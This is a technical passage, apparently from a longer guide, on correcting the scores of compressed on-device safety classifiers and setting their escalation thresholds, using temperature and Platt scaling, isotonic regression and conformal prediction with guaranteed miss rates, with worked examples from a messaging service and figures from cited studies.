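| Indonesian | 8,300 | 12,100 | 16% | 20% |

Suppose the phones escalate every message the model flags, and users receive 100,000 harmless messages a day in French. Compression would raise false escalations in French from 1,200 to 7,200 a day, or from 6% to 36% of the server's daily capacity. An operator who tested only in English would expect false escalations to fall slightly.

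According to the paper's introduction, the compressed model has better F1 and false-positive rates than the uncompressed model in English and five of the eight other languages. However, the paper's results show a higher false-positive rate in six of those eight languages and a lower one in none. The increase in French may be partly an artifact of the test, because the uncompressed model's French rate of 1.2% is well below its rate in any other language and below the 3.6% of the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B in French. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pruning or quantization, because only the compressed model was trained with distillation.

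The estimates suggest that the compressed model's faults differ by language. In German, it flags more harmless messages but misses fewer harmful ones, as it would if the German scores had simply shifted upwards. A higher threshold for German might undo most of that change. In French, Hindi and Indonesian, both kinds of error increase. A new threshold can reduce one only by increasing the other, so the model probably needs further training in these languages.

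Fedorov and colleagues report results only for the model's default safe-or-unsafe decisions, with no calibration figures. An operator would have to measure calibration near the escalation threshold separately in each language. Some newer compact guards, such as Na's ResponseGuard, are published with an expected calibration error (ECE), but that average can be low even when the scores in one language are badly wrong.

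## Correcting the scores of a compressed model

An operator can often repair a compressed model's scores without retraining it, by passing each score through a small function fitted on labelled messages.

### From the frozen build to the shipped correction

The order of the steps matters, because compression changes the scores that the correction has to fix.

1. Compress the model and freeze the build. Any later change makes a new build, which needs its own correction.
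2. Run the frozen build on a fresh calibration set and record the logits. Messages from training, distillation or range-setting don't count as fresh, because the model may fit them better than new ones.
3. Fit the correction on part of the calibration set.
4. Check it on the rest, by comparing the predicted and actual numbers of harmful messages around each threshold. Repeating this with several random splits shows how much the result depends on chance.
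5. Ship the correction in the same package as the build, so that an update can't replace one without the other.

A common shortcut is to fit the correction on the original model and reuse it after compression. If quantization shrinks the logits by 10%, the old correction does not account for that shrinkage.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one positive number T:

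corrected score = σ(z/T),

where σ turns a logit into a probability. A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.982. With T = 2, the logit becomes 2 and the score 0.881. Values of T above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them away from it.

Software chooses the T with the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. Suppose every message in the set has a logit of 4 or −4, and the logit has the correct sign 88.1% of the time. Without correction, the average log loss is 0.49 because the model is too confident in its mistakes. At T = 2, the model's confidence is also 88.1%, and the log loss reaches its minimum of 0.37.

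With only one number to fit, a hundred or so labelled examples can be enough to improve the scores usefully. They need to include a good number of harmful ones, but a hundred messages from ordinary traffic would probably include none.

Temperature scaling fails when compression shifts every logit by the same amount, because a logit of zero stays at zero whatever T is. Suppose compression adds 0.7 to every logit. A message with a true harm probability of 0.0056 then gets a score of 0.011. Setting T to 0.865 corrects that score, but it makes others worse, such as raising the score of a message with a true harm probability of 0.5 from 0.67 to 0.69.

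### Why the same messages are escalated

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the messages by harm score. The score is σ(z/T), where z is the model's logit for "harmful" minus its logit for "harmless". If one message has a higher z than another, it also has a higher z/T for any positive T, and because σ is an increasing function, it keeps the higher score.

Capacity and miss-rate thresholds depend only on the order of the scores, which the correction preserves, so an operator who resets either threshold afterward escalates exactly the same messages as before.

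Hu found the same pattern in content moderation models. Temperature scaling changed neither their decisions nor which items they were least confident about. When the half of the items Llama 3.1 8B was least confident about went to human reviewers, the model got 33% of the rest wrong, with or without temperature scaling.

The operator has to adjust the threshold when the scores change, though. If the operator applies T = 2 but leaves the threshold at 0.010, the phones will escalate every message with an original score above about 0.0001.

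Temperature scaling affects cost thresholds and tiers defined by a stated probability, unless the boundary is exactly 50%, where the logit is zero and scaling leaves it unchanged.

Correcting the scores also helps when several builds share a threshold. If quantization has shrunk the logits by 10% in one build but not in another, phones with the first build escalate about 3,500 more messages per million at a threshold of 0.010. Setting T to 0.9 in the first build removes the difference.

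With more than two classes, dividing the logits by T can change how messages rank. Suppose a model has separate logits for "scam", "harmless" and "threat". They are −1, 0 and −12 for message A, and all zero for message B. The scam probability is 0.27 for A and 0.33 for B. At T = 2, A's probability rises to 0.38 while B's stays at 0.33, so A now ranks higher. An operator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful classes, converting the total into one logit and dividing that by T.

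The order can also change if different groups of messages get different corrections. For example, lowering only the German scores moves German messages down relative to the others, so a capacity threshold escalates a different set. This can improve the ranking if the German scores were too high.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, named after the researcher John Platt, adds a shift to the stretch:

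corrected score = σ(az + b).

Here a scales the logits, as 1/T does in temperature scaling, and b shifts them all up or down. Software fits both by minimizing log loss. The order of the messages stays the same as long as a is positive. Because quantization can shift logits as well as stretch them, Platt scaling is usually a better starting point for a prefilter than temperature scaling.

The accuracy of the shift depends mainly on the number of harmful examples. If a is known and the calibration messages have low scores, as they do near the escalation threshold, the standard error of b is about 1/√h, where h is the number of harmful messages among them. With 100 harmful messages, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% margin is ±0.2 logits, so the corrected probabilities could be about 20% too high or too low.

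Platt scaling fails when no single straight line fits the logits, as can happen if compression raises the low logits and leaves the high ones unchanged. The fitted line may then be wrong at the threshold, particularly if most of the labelled messages have logits far from the threshold.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the calibration messages by score and starts with each label as its own estimate, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one up, the software merges the two and replaces both with their average, and it continues until the estimates never fall. For seven messages in order of rising score:

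- labels: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1
- corrected scores: 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1

The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve. But each step is a separate estimate of a harm rate, so the method needs much more data. With 30 harmful messages on a low step, the 95% margin of error is still about 36% of the rate. Ten reasonably accurate steps would require several hundred harmful messages, plus the many harmless ones with similar scores.

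With too little data, isotonic regression fits chance patterns in the calibration set. It also gives a score of exactly zero to every message that scored below the lowest-scoring harmful example, so a cost threshold would never escalate them.

The flat steps are a problem even with plenty of data. If 50,000 messages share the step where the capacity threshold falls, the operator can't use the corrected score to choose which 20,000 to escalate. The operator can keep the original logit to break such ties.

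### Correcting for the share of harmful messages

Calibration sets usually contain far more harm than ordinary traffic, because otherwise they would have to be enormous. A correction fitted on such a set gives probabilities for a world with that much harm. To convert them, the operator adds a constant to the corrected logit:

shift = ln(π/(1−π)) − ln(c/(1−c)),

where π is the share of harmful messages in ordinary traffic and c is their share in the calibration set. If half of the calibration set is harmful, the second term is zero. With π at 0.001, the shift is −6.91.

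By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is harmful are the overall odds of harm multiplied by how much more common the message's score is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. A different mix of harmful and harmless messages changes only the overall odds.

The table shows what the messaging service's thresholds become on the scale of a half-harmful calibration set.

| Purpose of threshold | Harm probability in the service | Score on the balanced scale |
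|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 5% | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Minimise cost | 0.0056 | 0.85 |
| Stay within capacity | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| Send to priority human review | 0.5 | 0.999 |

On the balanced scale, the tier for priority human review starts at a score of 0.999. An 8-bit output with a maximum score of 0.996 can't reach that boundary, so the tier would stay empty. The maximum score corresponds to a harm probability of only about 20% in the service. The phone can instead apply the boundary directly as a logit of 6.91.

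The shift has to be applied after dividing by the temperature. If T = 2 is right for a balanced calibration set, then for the earlier message with a logit of 4, dividing by 2 and subtracting 6.91 gives −4.91, a harm probability of 0.7%. This is only just above the cost threshold, even though the message's uncorrected score was 0.982. Subtracting before dividing would give 19%, about 26 times too high.

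The phone doesn't have to do any of these conversions. The operator can work backwards from a harm probability of 0.0056, whose logit is −5.19, to the model's own logit:

2 × (−5.19 + 6.91) = 3.44.

The phone then escalates every message whose logit is at least 3.44.

The shift works only if harmless messages in the calibration set score like harmless messages in the service, and harmful messages in the set score like harmful ones in the service. Benchmarks often break this assumption on purpose. XSTest, for example, contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Ordinary harmless messages would rarely score as high as those prompts, so a high score is stronger evidence of harm in the service than in the benchmark. The corrected scores would be too low, and the phones would escalate too few messages.

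The operator can test the corrected scores on unlabelled traffic. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of harmful messages, which is about 1,000 a day in the messaging service. Both the test and the shift need a separate estimate of that number. If the shift assumes that 0.1% of messages are harmful and the true rate is 0.2%, the low scores will be about half what they should be.

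Some operators will have weighted their calibration messages to match ordinary traffic, for instance after labelling extra messages near the threshold. A Platt or isotonic fit with those weights already accounts for the real share of harmful messages, so applying the shift as well would correct for it twice.

### How well correction works after quantization

After Kuang and Wong applied temperature scaling to their quantized image classifiers, most of the networks were well calibrated on everyday photographs, but MobileOne with 4-bit weights was not. On the tissue images, every network with 4-bit weights and activations still had large gaps between confidence and accuracy. These networks had also lost much of their accuracy, and Kuang and Wong conclude that a model's performance before correction limits what temperature scaling can achieve.

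Language models show a similar limit. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions on science and common-sense questions. Quantization worsened calibration in 41 of 48 measurements, but by more than 5% in only 16, none of which came from Mistral 7B.

Zhong and colleagues then tried three corrections on the quantized Mistral model, using two quantization methods and two ways of obtaining a confidence score. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was between 0.249 and 0.251 in all four cases. A confidence of 0.5 for every answer would give exactly 0.25, so temperature scaling had apparently moved nearly all the confidence scores to about 0.5. Isotonic regression gave Brier scores from 0.248 to 0.298. A result clearly above 0.25 suggests that the fitted step function didn't suit the test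 questions.

The third correction, the researchers' own, was a soft prompt, a set of 256 trainable vectors placed in front of the input. They trained the vectors on questions from the same two datasets and kept the model's weights frozen. Soft prompts had the lowest Brier score in three of four cases, at 0.176, 0.181 and 0.244. In the fourth, they scored 0.286, compared with 0.248 for isotonic regression. That result is an exception to Zhong and colleagues' claim that soft prompts beat both alternatives on every metric.

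Soft prompts did win every comparison on the paper's other metric, the average gap between the model's confidence in each answer and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). But the Brier scores are better evidence, because this metric can reward overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 in every answer gives an average gap of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30.

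A soft prompt also changes the model's answers. With one of the quantization methods, it raised Mistral's accuracy on the science questions from 64.8% to 74.6%. In a prefilter, it could improve or worsen the ranking of messages, so the operator would have to treat the result as a new build and set every threshold again. The phone would also have to process 256 extra positions with each message.

Correcting scores to match labels can move a quantized model further from the original. Yang and colleagues measured this on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Before correction, the 4-bit models gave the same answer as the originals 82.5% of the time. Temperature scaling left that figure unchanged because it never changes a model's top answer. Isotonic regression raised accuracy from 68.3% to 69.9% but lowered agreement with the originals to 77.1%.

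A cost threshold needs scores that match the labels. But an operator who has already tested the original model thoroughly may prefer a compressed build that escalates the same messages as the original, and can fit the correction to the original's logits instead of to the labels.

### Results for safety classifiers

These experiments mostly used uncompressed guard models and moderators, so the results show how much correction can help with this kind of task, but not how much it helps after a model is compressed.

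Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the items in *Safety-Flag* and tested it on the other half. The table gives the averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
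| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

These are large improvements, but an error of 0.04 still matters for a prefilter. On the balanced scale, the cost threshold is 0.85. If the true value at that score is between 0.81 and 0.89, the harm probability in the messaging service is between 0.004 and 0.008.

Llama 3.1 8B still had the highest ECE, probably because its main problem is that it flags too many items. A temperature can lower the confidence of those flags but can't change any of them to "harmless". Platt scaling with a negative b could. Further training by distillation from a reasoning model cut the share of harmless items that Llama 3.1 8B flagged from 85% to 17%, but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 8% to 21%. The distilled version had an ECE of 0.109 without any correction.

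A model that starts out well calibrated can still benefit. Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature.

A temperature fitted on one kind of text may not suit another. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for their nine guard models on XSTest and applied them to other datasets. Average ECE on replies fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for the first Llama Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. For three of the models, they also fitted a temperature on 100 examples from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of the test sets. The table shows the models' ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts.

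| Model | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

A hundred relevant examples helped much more than the 450 prompts in XSTest, but the remaining errors were still large. An operator will probably need more data, or a correction that includes a shift.

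Liu and colleagues also tested two corrections that need no labels, and both are risky for a prefilter. Contextual calibration runs the model on a blank input and shifts the logits so that this input would score 0.5. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the method adds about 4.5 to all its harm logits. This reduced the model's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but contextual calibration raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. In the messaging service, a blank message should score close to zero, so the assumption that it should score 0.5 would be false.

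Batch calibration averages the model's predictions over a batch of unlabelled items and shifts the logits as if both classes should be equally common. On 100 prompts that were all harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. In the messaging service, where calibrated scores average 0.001, it would add 6.91 to every logit and exactly cancel the correction for the share of harmful messages.

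## Setting risk tiers with a guaranteed miss rate

An operator can limit the miss rate with conformal prediction, which sets the escalation threshold by ranking the scores of known harmful messages. The bound on the miss rate holds no matter how poorly calibrated the scores are, but with a poor model, the phones have to escalate more harmless messages to stay within it.

### The threshold from ranked scores

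Split conformal prediction, the version described here, uses labelled examples that played no part in building the model. To keep the miss rate at or below α, the operator takes three steps:

1. Freeze the build and run it on n fresh harmful messages.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number.

With 199 harmful messages and a limit of 5%, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10. The threshold is the tenth-lowest of their scores, and the phones escalate every message that scores at or above it.

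To see why this works, suppose that a new harmful message joins the 199 and that the 200 messages are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The new message is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at most α. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. The only requirement on the model is that it scores every message in the same way.

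The simpler rule of letting 5% of the sample fall below the threshold is slightly too lenient. With 200 harmful messages, it puts the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so ten fall below. A new harmful message then falls below the threshold with probability 11/201, or about 5.5%.

With fewer than 19 harmful messages, k is zero, and the operator can meet a 5% limit only by escalating every message. The phones escalate every message whose score ties with the threshold, so ties don't raise the miss rate above the limit, but ties can add many escalations.

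### Which harmful messages to use

The calibration messages have to resemble the harmful messages that the phones will receive. Messages that the phones escalated and the server confirmed as harmful are unsuitable, though they are the easiest to collect, because none of them scored below the old threshold. A new threshold set from them therefore can't be lower than the old one. In the messaging service, calibrating on them would give a threshold of at least 0.010 and an apparent miss rate under 5%, although the phones miss 10% of harmful messages at 0.010.

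A sound sample has to include messages that the phones would not have escalated, from users who agree to share them. Because only one message in 1,000 is harmful, finding 199 harmful ones by random sampling requires checking about 200,000 messages, which would take the server ten days at full capacity.

Near-copies also weaken the guarantee. If the 199 messages come from 20 scam campaigns, they provide little evidence about the next campaign because the sample size is effectively 20. Keeping one message from each campaign avoids this but leaves far fewer examples. The guarantee also no longer holds if the build changes or if senders adapt their messages to the threshold.

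### A guarantee for the one threshold that ships

The 5% bound applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The operator collects only one, so the true miss rate of the resulting threshold may be higher or lower than 5%. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) show that this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1 if no two scores tie.

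For n = 199 and k = 10, the miss rate averages 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of such thresholds miss more than 5% of harmful messages. One in 20 misses more than about 7.8%, or about 78 messages a day in the messaging service instead of 50.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed the same problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and, for each one, chose a threshold that kept the error they wanted to limit to at most 5% in the sample. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

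Their remedy is to choose a stricter rank. Neyman-Pearson classification limits the more serious error with high probability and then makes the other error as small as possible. For a prefilter, the operator takes the largest k for which

Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j) ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, and δ is the accepted risk that the miss rate exceeds α. The sum is the probability that fewer than k of the n calibration messages come from the lowest-scoring share α of all harmful messages. When that happens, the k-th lowest score is too high a threshold, and the phones miss more than a share α of harmful messages.

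With 199 messages and both α and δ at 5%, k falls from 10 to 5. A threshold set at the fifth-lowest score exceeds the miss-rate limit 2.7% of the time. Setting it at the sixth-lowest would exceed the limit 6.4% of the time, which is more than δ allows. The table compares the two rules at other sample sizes.

| Harmful calibration messages | k for a 5% average | k for 95% confidence | Average miss rate with the stricter k |
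|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 199 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 499 | 25 | 17 | 3.4% |
| 1,999 | 100 | 84 | 4.2% |

The stricter rule requires many more escalations when the sample is small. In the messaging service, a 5% miss rate takes 30,000 escalations a day. Reducing it to 2.5% means catching another 25 harmful messages, and at most one in 500 messages scoring below 0.002 is harmful, so this takes at least 12,500 more escalations a day. With 1,999 calibration messages, the same confidence takes as few as 4,000 extra escalations a day, so collecting harmful examples can greatly reduce the server's workload.

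The smallest usable sample follows from setting k to 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score of all. This works if (1 − α)^n is at most δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 harmful messages for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

Some operators will have fewer than 59 harmful messages. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer data set with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, about half the minimum. They propose a threshold that needs no minimum sample, but it assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Collecting 59 harmful messages is safer, because a prefilter's threshold lies in the tail of the harmful scores, where a wrong assumption about their distribution causes the most error.

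The average guarantee is enough for an operator who often sets new thresholds, using fresh calibration messages each time, because the good and bad samples balance out. The operator should use the stricter rule for a threshold that will stay in use for months or that backs a public promise.

### Building the three tiers

The same method can set both boundaries in the messaging service, using harmful messages for the lower one and harmless messages for the upper one.

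| Tier | Where it starts | Guarantee, each with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | lowest possible score | at most 5% of harmful messages fall here |
| Server check | fifth-lowest score of 199 harmful messages | none |
| Priority human review | just above the highest score of 30,000 harmless messages | at most 1 in 10,000 harmless messages falls here |

The sample size of 30,000 comes from the minimum-sample formula with α = 0.0001. The operator draws slightly more than 30,000 messages at random, but few need labelling because reviewers read them from the highest score down and stop at the first harmless one.

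This upper boundary replaces the earlier rule that a message goes to priority review at a harm probability of 50%. It limits the harmless messages sent to priority review to about 100 a day, even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that half the messages in the tier are harmful, because that would also require at least 100 harmful messages a day to score above the boundary.

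Each guarantee may fail 5% of the time, so the operator can be only 90% confident that both hold. Lowering each guarantee's failure rate to 2.5% restores 95% confidence in both. With 199 harmful messages, k then falls from 5 to 4.

The stricter rule would send the server an average of at least 42,500 messages a day, more than twice its capacity, so for now the threshold has to stay at 0.010. The operator can still use the 199 harmful messages to estimate what miss rate it can promise at that threshold. About 20 of them would score below 0.010. For such rates, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. With this interval, the operator can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most about 14%.

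### Guarantees for each language and kind of harm

If 90% of harmful messages are in English and the phones miss 3% of those, they can miss 23% in the other languages and still meet a 5% limit overall.

Group-balanced conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group using only that group's calibration messages, so the guarantee holds within each group. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues point out that these group samples are often small even when the whole data set is large, which makes the average guarantee least informative where people most want to use it. With the stricter rule, each language needs 59 harmful messages for a 5% limit. To be 95% confident about eight languages at once, the operator can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the minimum to 99 messages per language.

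This method suits language because the phone can identify a message's language before it applies a threshold. It is harder to use for kinds of harm. The phone can't apply a separate threshold to rental scams, for example, because it can't identify in advance which messages about flats are scams. The operator can instead compute a threshold for each kind of scam and apply the lowest one to every message. This keeps the miss rate within the limit for every kind, but the kind that the model recognises worst then determines how many messages the phones escalate.

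Using a model with a separate score for each kind of harm takes fewer resources. The phone escalates a message if any score reaches the threshold for that kind of harm. A missed rental scam must have scored below the rental scam threshold, so the guarantee for rental scams holds whatever the other scores are.

### When some misses are worse than others

A miss rate counts every missed message equally. Conformal risk control replaces that count with a loss, which can be any number from 0 to a maximum B, provided that lowering the threshold never increases it. The operator chooses the highest threshold t for which

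(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(t) is the loss on calibration message i. The expected loss on a new harmful message is then at most α. If every miss costs 1, this gives the same threshold as before. With 199 messages and α at 0.05, the losses may add up to 9, so nine messages may fall below the threshold, and it lies at the tenth-lowest score.

Suppose a missed investment scam counts as 1 and a missed nuisance message as 0.2. The same total of 9 allows five missed investment scams and 20 missed nuisance messages. The operator has to choose the weights before looking at the scores.

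Graded losses also help when a scam campaign sends many near-copies of a message. The operator can treat each campaign as one calibration item, with a loss equal to the share of its messages that score below the threshold. The guarantee then applies to the average share of messages missed in a new campaign, if new campaigns resemble past ones. This uses all the messages without counting near-copies as independent evidence.

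Like the basic method, conformal risk control has a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. Huang compared it with risk-controlling prediction sets, whose guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, on marking tumours in medical images. The loss was the share of tumour pixels that the model missed, and the goal was to keep its average over the worst cases within a limit at least 80% of the time. Risk-controlling prediction sets met this goal, but conformal risk control did not. A prefilter operator could use the same average over the worst cases to limit the damage from the campaigns that the phones handle worst.

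### What compression leaves intact

The ranking argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. It holds for a quantized, pruned or distilled model as well as for the original, as long as the operator freezes the build before using the calibration messages. If the operator tries several builds on those messages and keeps the one with the fewest escalations, the guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of build then depends on the calibration messages. The operator needs a separate set of messages to compare builds.

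After recalibration, compression raises the escalation rate rather than the miss rate. In the earlier example, pruning left 50 rental scams a day with the same score as 50,000 harmless messages. At a threshold of 0.002, that would raise the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Recalibrating on a set that includes these scams in proportion would lower the threshold and bring the miss rate back to about 5%, but escalations would rise from 30,000 a day to more than 80,000.

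*Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) measures this effect in language models that classify text. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels for each text, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, here 90%. A less informative model needs larger sets to reach 90%. Set size corresponds to a prefilter's escalation rate, because a phone escalates every message whose set includes "harmful".

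The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with half the weights in its main layers removed, tested on encyclopedia entries with 14 possible labels. Wanda and SparseGPT are standard pruning methods. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right label.

| Pruning method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 31.0% | 90.1% | 11.2 |
| Wanda with the new method | 29.5% | 90.2% | 9.0 |
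| SparseGPT | 34.7% | 90.1% | 10.1 |
| SparseGPT with the new method | 36.6% | 90.2% | 8.6 |

Every pruned model reached the target, although none had accuracy much above a third. Their sets were not very useful, because random guessing could reach 90% coverage by listing 12.6 of the 14 labels on average, and even the best result in the table is a modest improvement on that. In a test on the larger Llama-3-8B, the unpruned model needed 4.5 labels per set. SparseGPT raised that to 8.9, and the new method reduced it to 7.2, all at about 90% coverage.

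The new method changes which weights a pruning program removes. For each weight, it estimates how much setting it to zero would change the score of the right label on a set of labelled examples. It then combines this estimate with the program's usual measure of importance. Much of the benefit comes from using labelled examples. When Shihab and colleagues combined Wanda with an older measure that also uses them, the sets averaged 9.2 labels, too close to the new method's 9.0 to show a real difference.

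A variant that concentrates on labels near the conformal threshold did better, with 8.4 labels for Wanda and 7.8 for SparseGPT. With Wanda, the variant took almost nine times as long as ordinary pruning, but pruning is done only once and not on the user's device. The result suggests that developers of a prefilter should protect scores near the escalation threshold when they prune, but these experiments had no rare class and no threshold as low as a prefilter's.

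### How far compression can move the threshold

Shihab and colleagues also prove that if compression changes every calibration score by at most ε, the conformal threshold moves by at most ε. At least k of the original scores are at or below the old threshold. After compression, those scores are at most ε above it, so the new k-th lowest score is too. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the threshold can't fall by more than ε.

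Suppose quantization changes no logit by more than 0.1. The threshold may fall by up to 0.1 and a message's logit may rise by up to 0.1, so the phones can start escalating a message only if its original logit was at most 0.2 below the old threshold. In the messaging service, about 5,800 messages a day lie within one logit above the threshold of 0.002. If messages are equally dense just below it, the phones will escalate at most about 1,200 more messages a day than the original 30,000.

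This bound is useful for planning server capacity before calibration, but it depends on the largest change in any message's logit. If most logits move by 0.05 but one unusual message's logit moves by 3, the bound is too loose to be much use. The bound also doesn't justify keeping the old threshold. An operator who has the harmful messages can run the new build on them and compute the new threshold exactly.

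### Deciding what the device may answer alone

Some systems let the device give final answers, so they need a guarantee about the inputs it doesn't escalate. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides one by comparing the device with the server model. The device gives a set of possible labels, which is acceptable if the server model would assign those labels a total probability of at least, say, 80%.

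The device can't check this without calling the server, so it has to predict it. The developers first run both models on reference inputs and record which of the device's answers are acceptable. They use some of these inputs to train a small predictor of acceptability and keep the rest for validation. When a batch of new inputs arrives, the device ranks the new and validation inputs together by predicted acceptability and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, it estimates the share of unacceptable answers among the new inputs that remain:

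(b / (v + 1)) × (u + 1) / r,

where b is the size of the batch, v is the number of validation inputs, u is the number of unacceptable validation inputs still in the ranking and r is the number of new inputs still in it. The device stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level. It answers the remaining inputs itself and escalates the ones it removed.

For example, a batch might have 100 new inputs, with 500 validation inputs and a permitted level of 25%. If 60 new inputs and 70 unacceptable validation inputs remain, the estimated share of unacceptable answers is (100/501) × (71/60), or 23.6%. This is below 25%, so the device can answer those 60. If the validation and new inputs are exchangeable, the expected share of unacceptable answers among those the device gives is at most 25%.

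Huang and colleagues compared this method with the usual rule of escalating low-confidence inputs. On photographs and radio signals, where the device models were overconfident, the confidence rule missed its targets, but conformal alignment met them. On multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, the device model was underconfident, so the confidence rule met its targets but escalated more than necessary. With a target of 75% acceptable answers, conformal alignment cut escalations by about 60%, while the label sets grew by 20%.

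This guarantee doesn't limit misses, so a prefilter needs one that covers only harmful messages. Nearly all of the messaging service's traffic is harmless, so a phone that labels every message "harmless" would give an acceptable answer more than 99% of the time if the server model is accurate. It would meet a 95% target while escalating nothing and missing every harmful message.

Using the server as the reference still helps in collecting those messages. Escalation protects users only from messages the server can recognise, so an operator can reasonably calibrate on the harmful messages the server catches. The guarantee then limits the share of such messages that stays on the phones.

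People still have to confirm what the server flags. If the server wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, it will produce about 900 correct flags and 999 false ones in a random sample of a million messages. Many of the falsely flagged messages would have very low scores on the phone, and including them in the calibration set would push the threshold far lower than necessary.

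## Keeping thresholds valid across builds and over time

A guaranteed miss rate applies to one build and one kind of traffic, and both change after release. Developers ship new model files, phones get new system software, and scammers write new messages. The operator can easily set a threshold for a new build by running the build on messages that already have labels, but changes in the traffic are much harder to notice because nobody reviews the messages that stay on the phones.

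### When the settings change but the threshold doesn't

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested what happens when a threshold calibrated in one setting of a model is used in another. They used eight small language models and four benchmarks with fixed answer options. Each model ran in twelve settings, which combined three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The trained model, prompts and questions stayed the same across settings.

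For each setting, they computed a conformal threshold with a target of 90% coverage, the share of label sets that contain the right answer. In a prefilter, lower coverage corresponds to more misses. The table shows averages over the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 other settings |
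|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The direction of the error also varied. With Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, thresholds from other settings raised average coverage to 94.6% at a temperature of 0.5. Across all four temperatures, they lowered it to 56.7%, and to 22.0% in the worst case.

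These figures mix changes in precision with changes in temperature. In a prefilter, the temperature changes when developers ship a new score correction. If there are two classes, the operator can compensate by rescaling the threshold's logit in the same way. Doula and Mühlhäuser's models had no such simple conversion, because the temperature acted on each token of an answer before the software combined them.

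### The most cautious threshold

Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to compute a threshold for every setting and use the most cautious one everywhere. This keeps the guarantee in each setting, because a more cautious threshold can only add labels to a set.

The drawback is larger prediction sets. For the 4-bit models, averaged over the four temperatures, sets on CommonsenseQA grew from 2.0 to 3.8 of the five possible answers, with coverage of 97%. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, they grew from 7.1 to 8.9. Gemma-2-2B's sets on DBpedia-14 grew from 3.5 to 12.0 of 14 labels, which makes them nearly useless.

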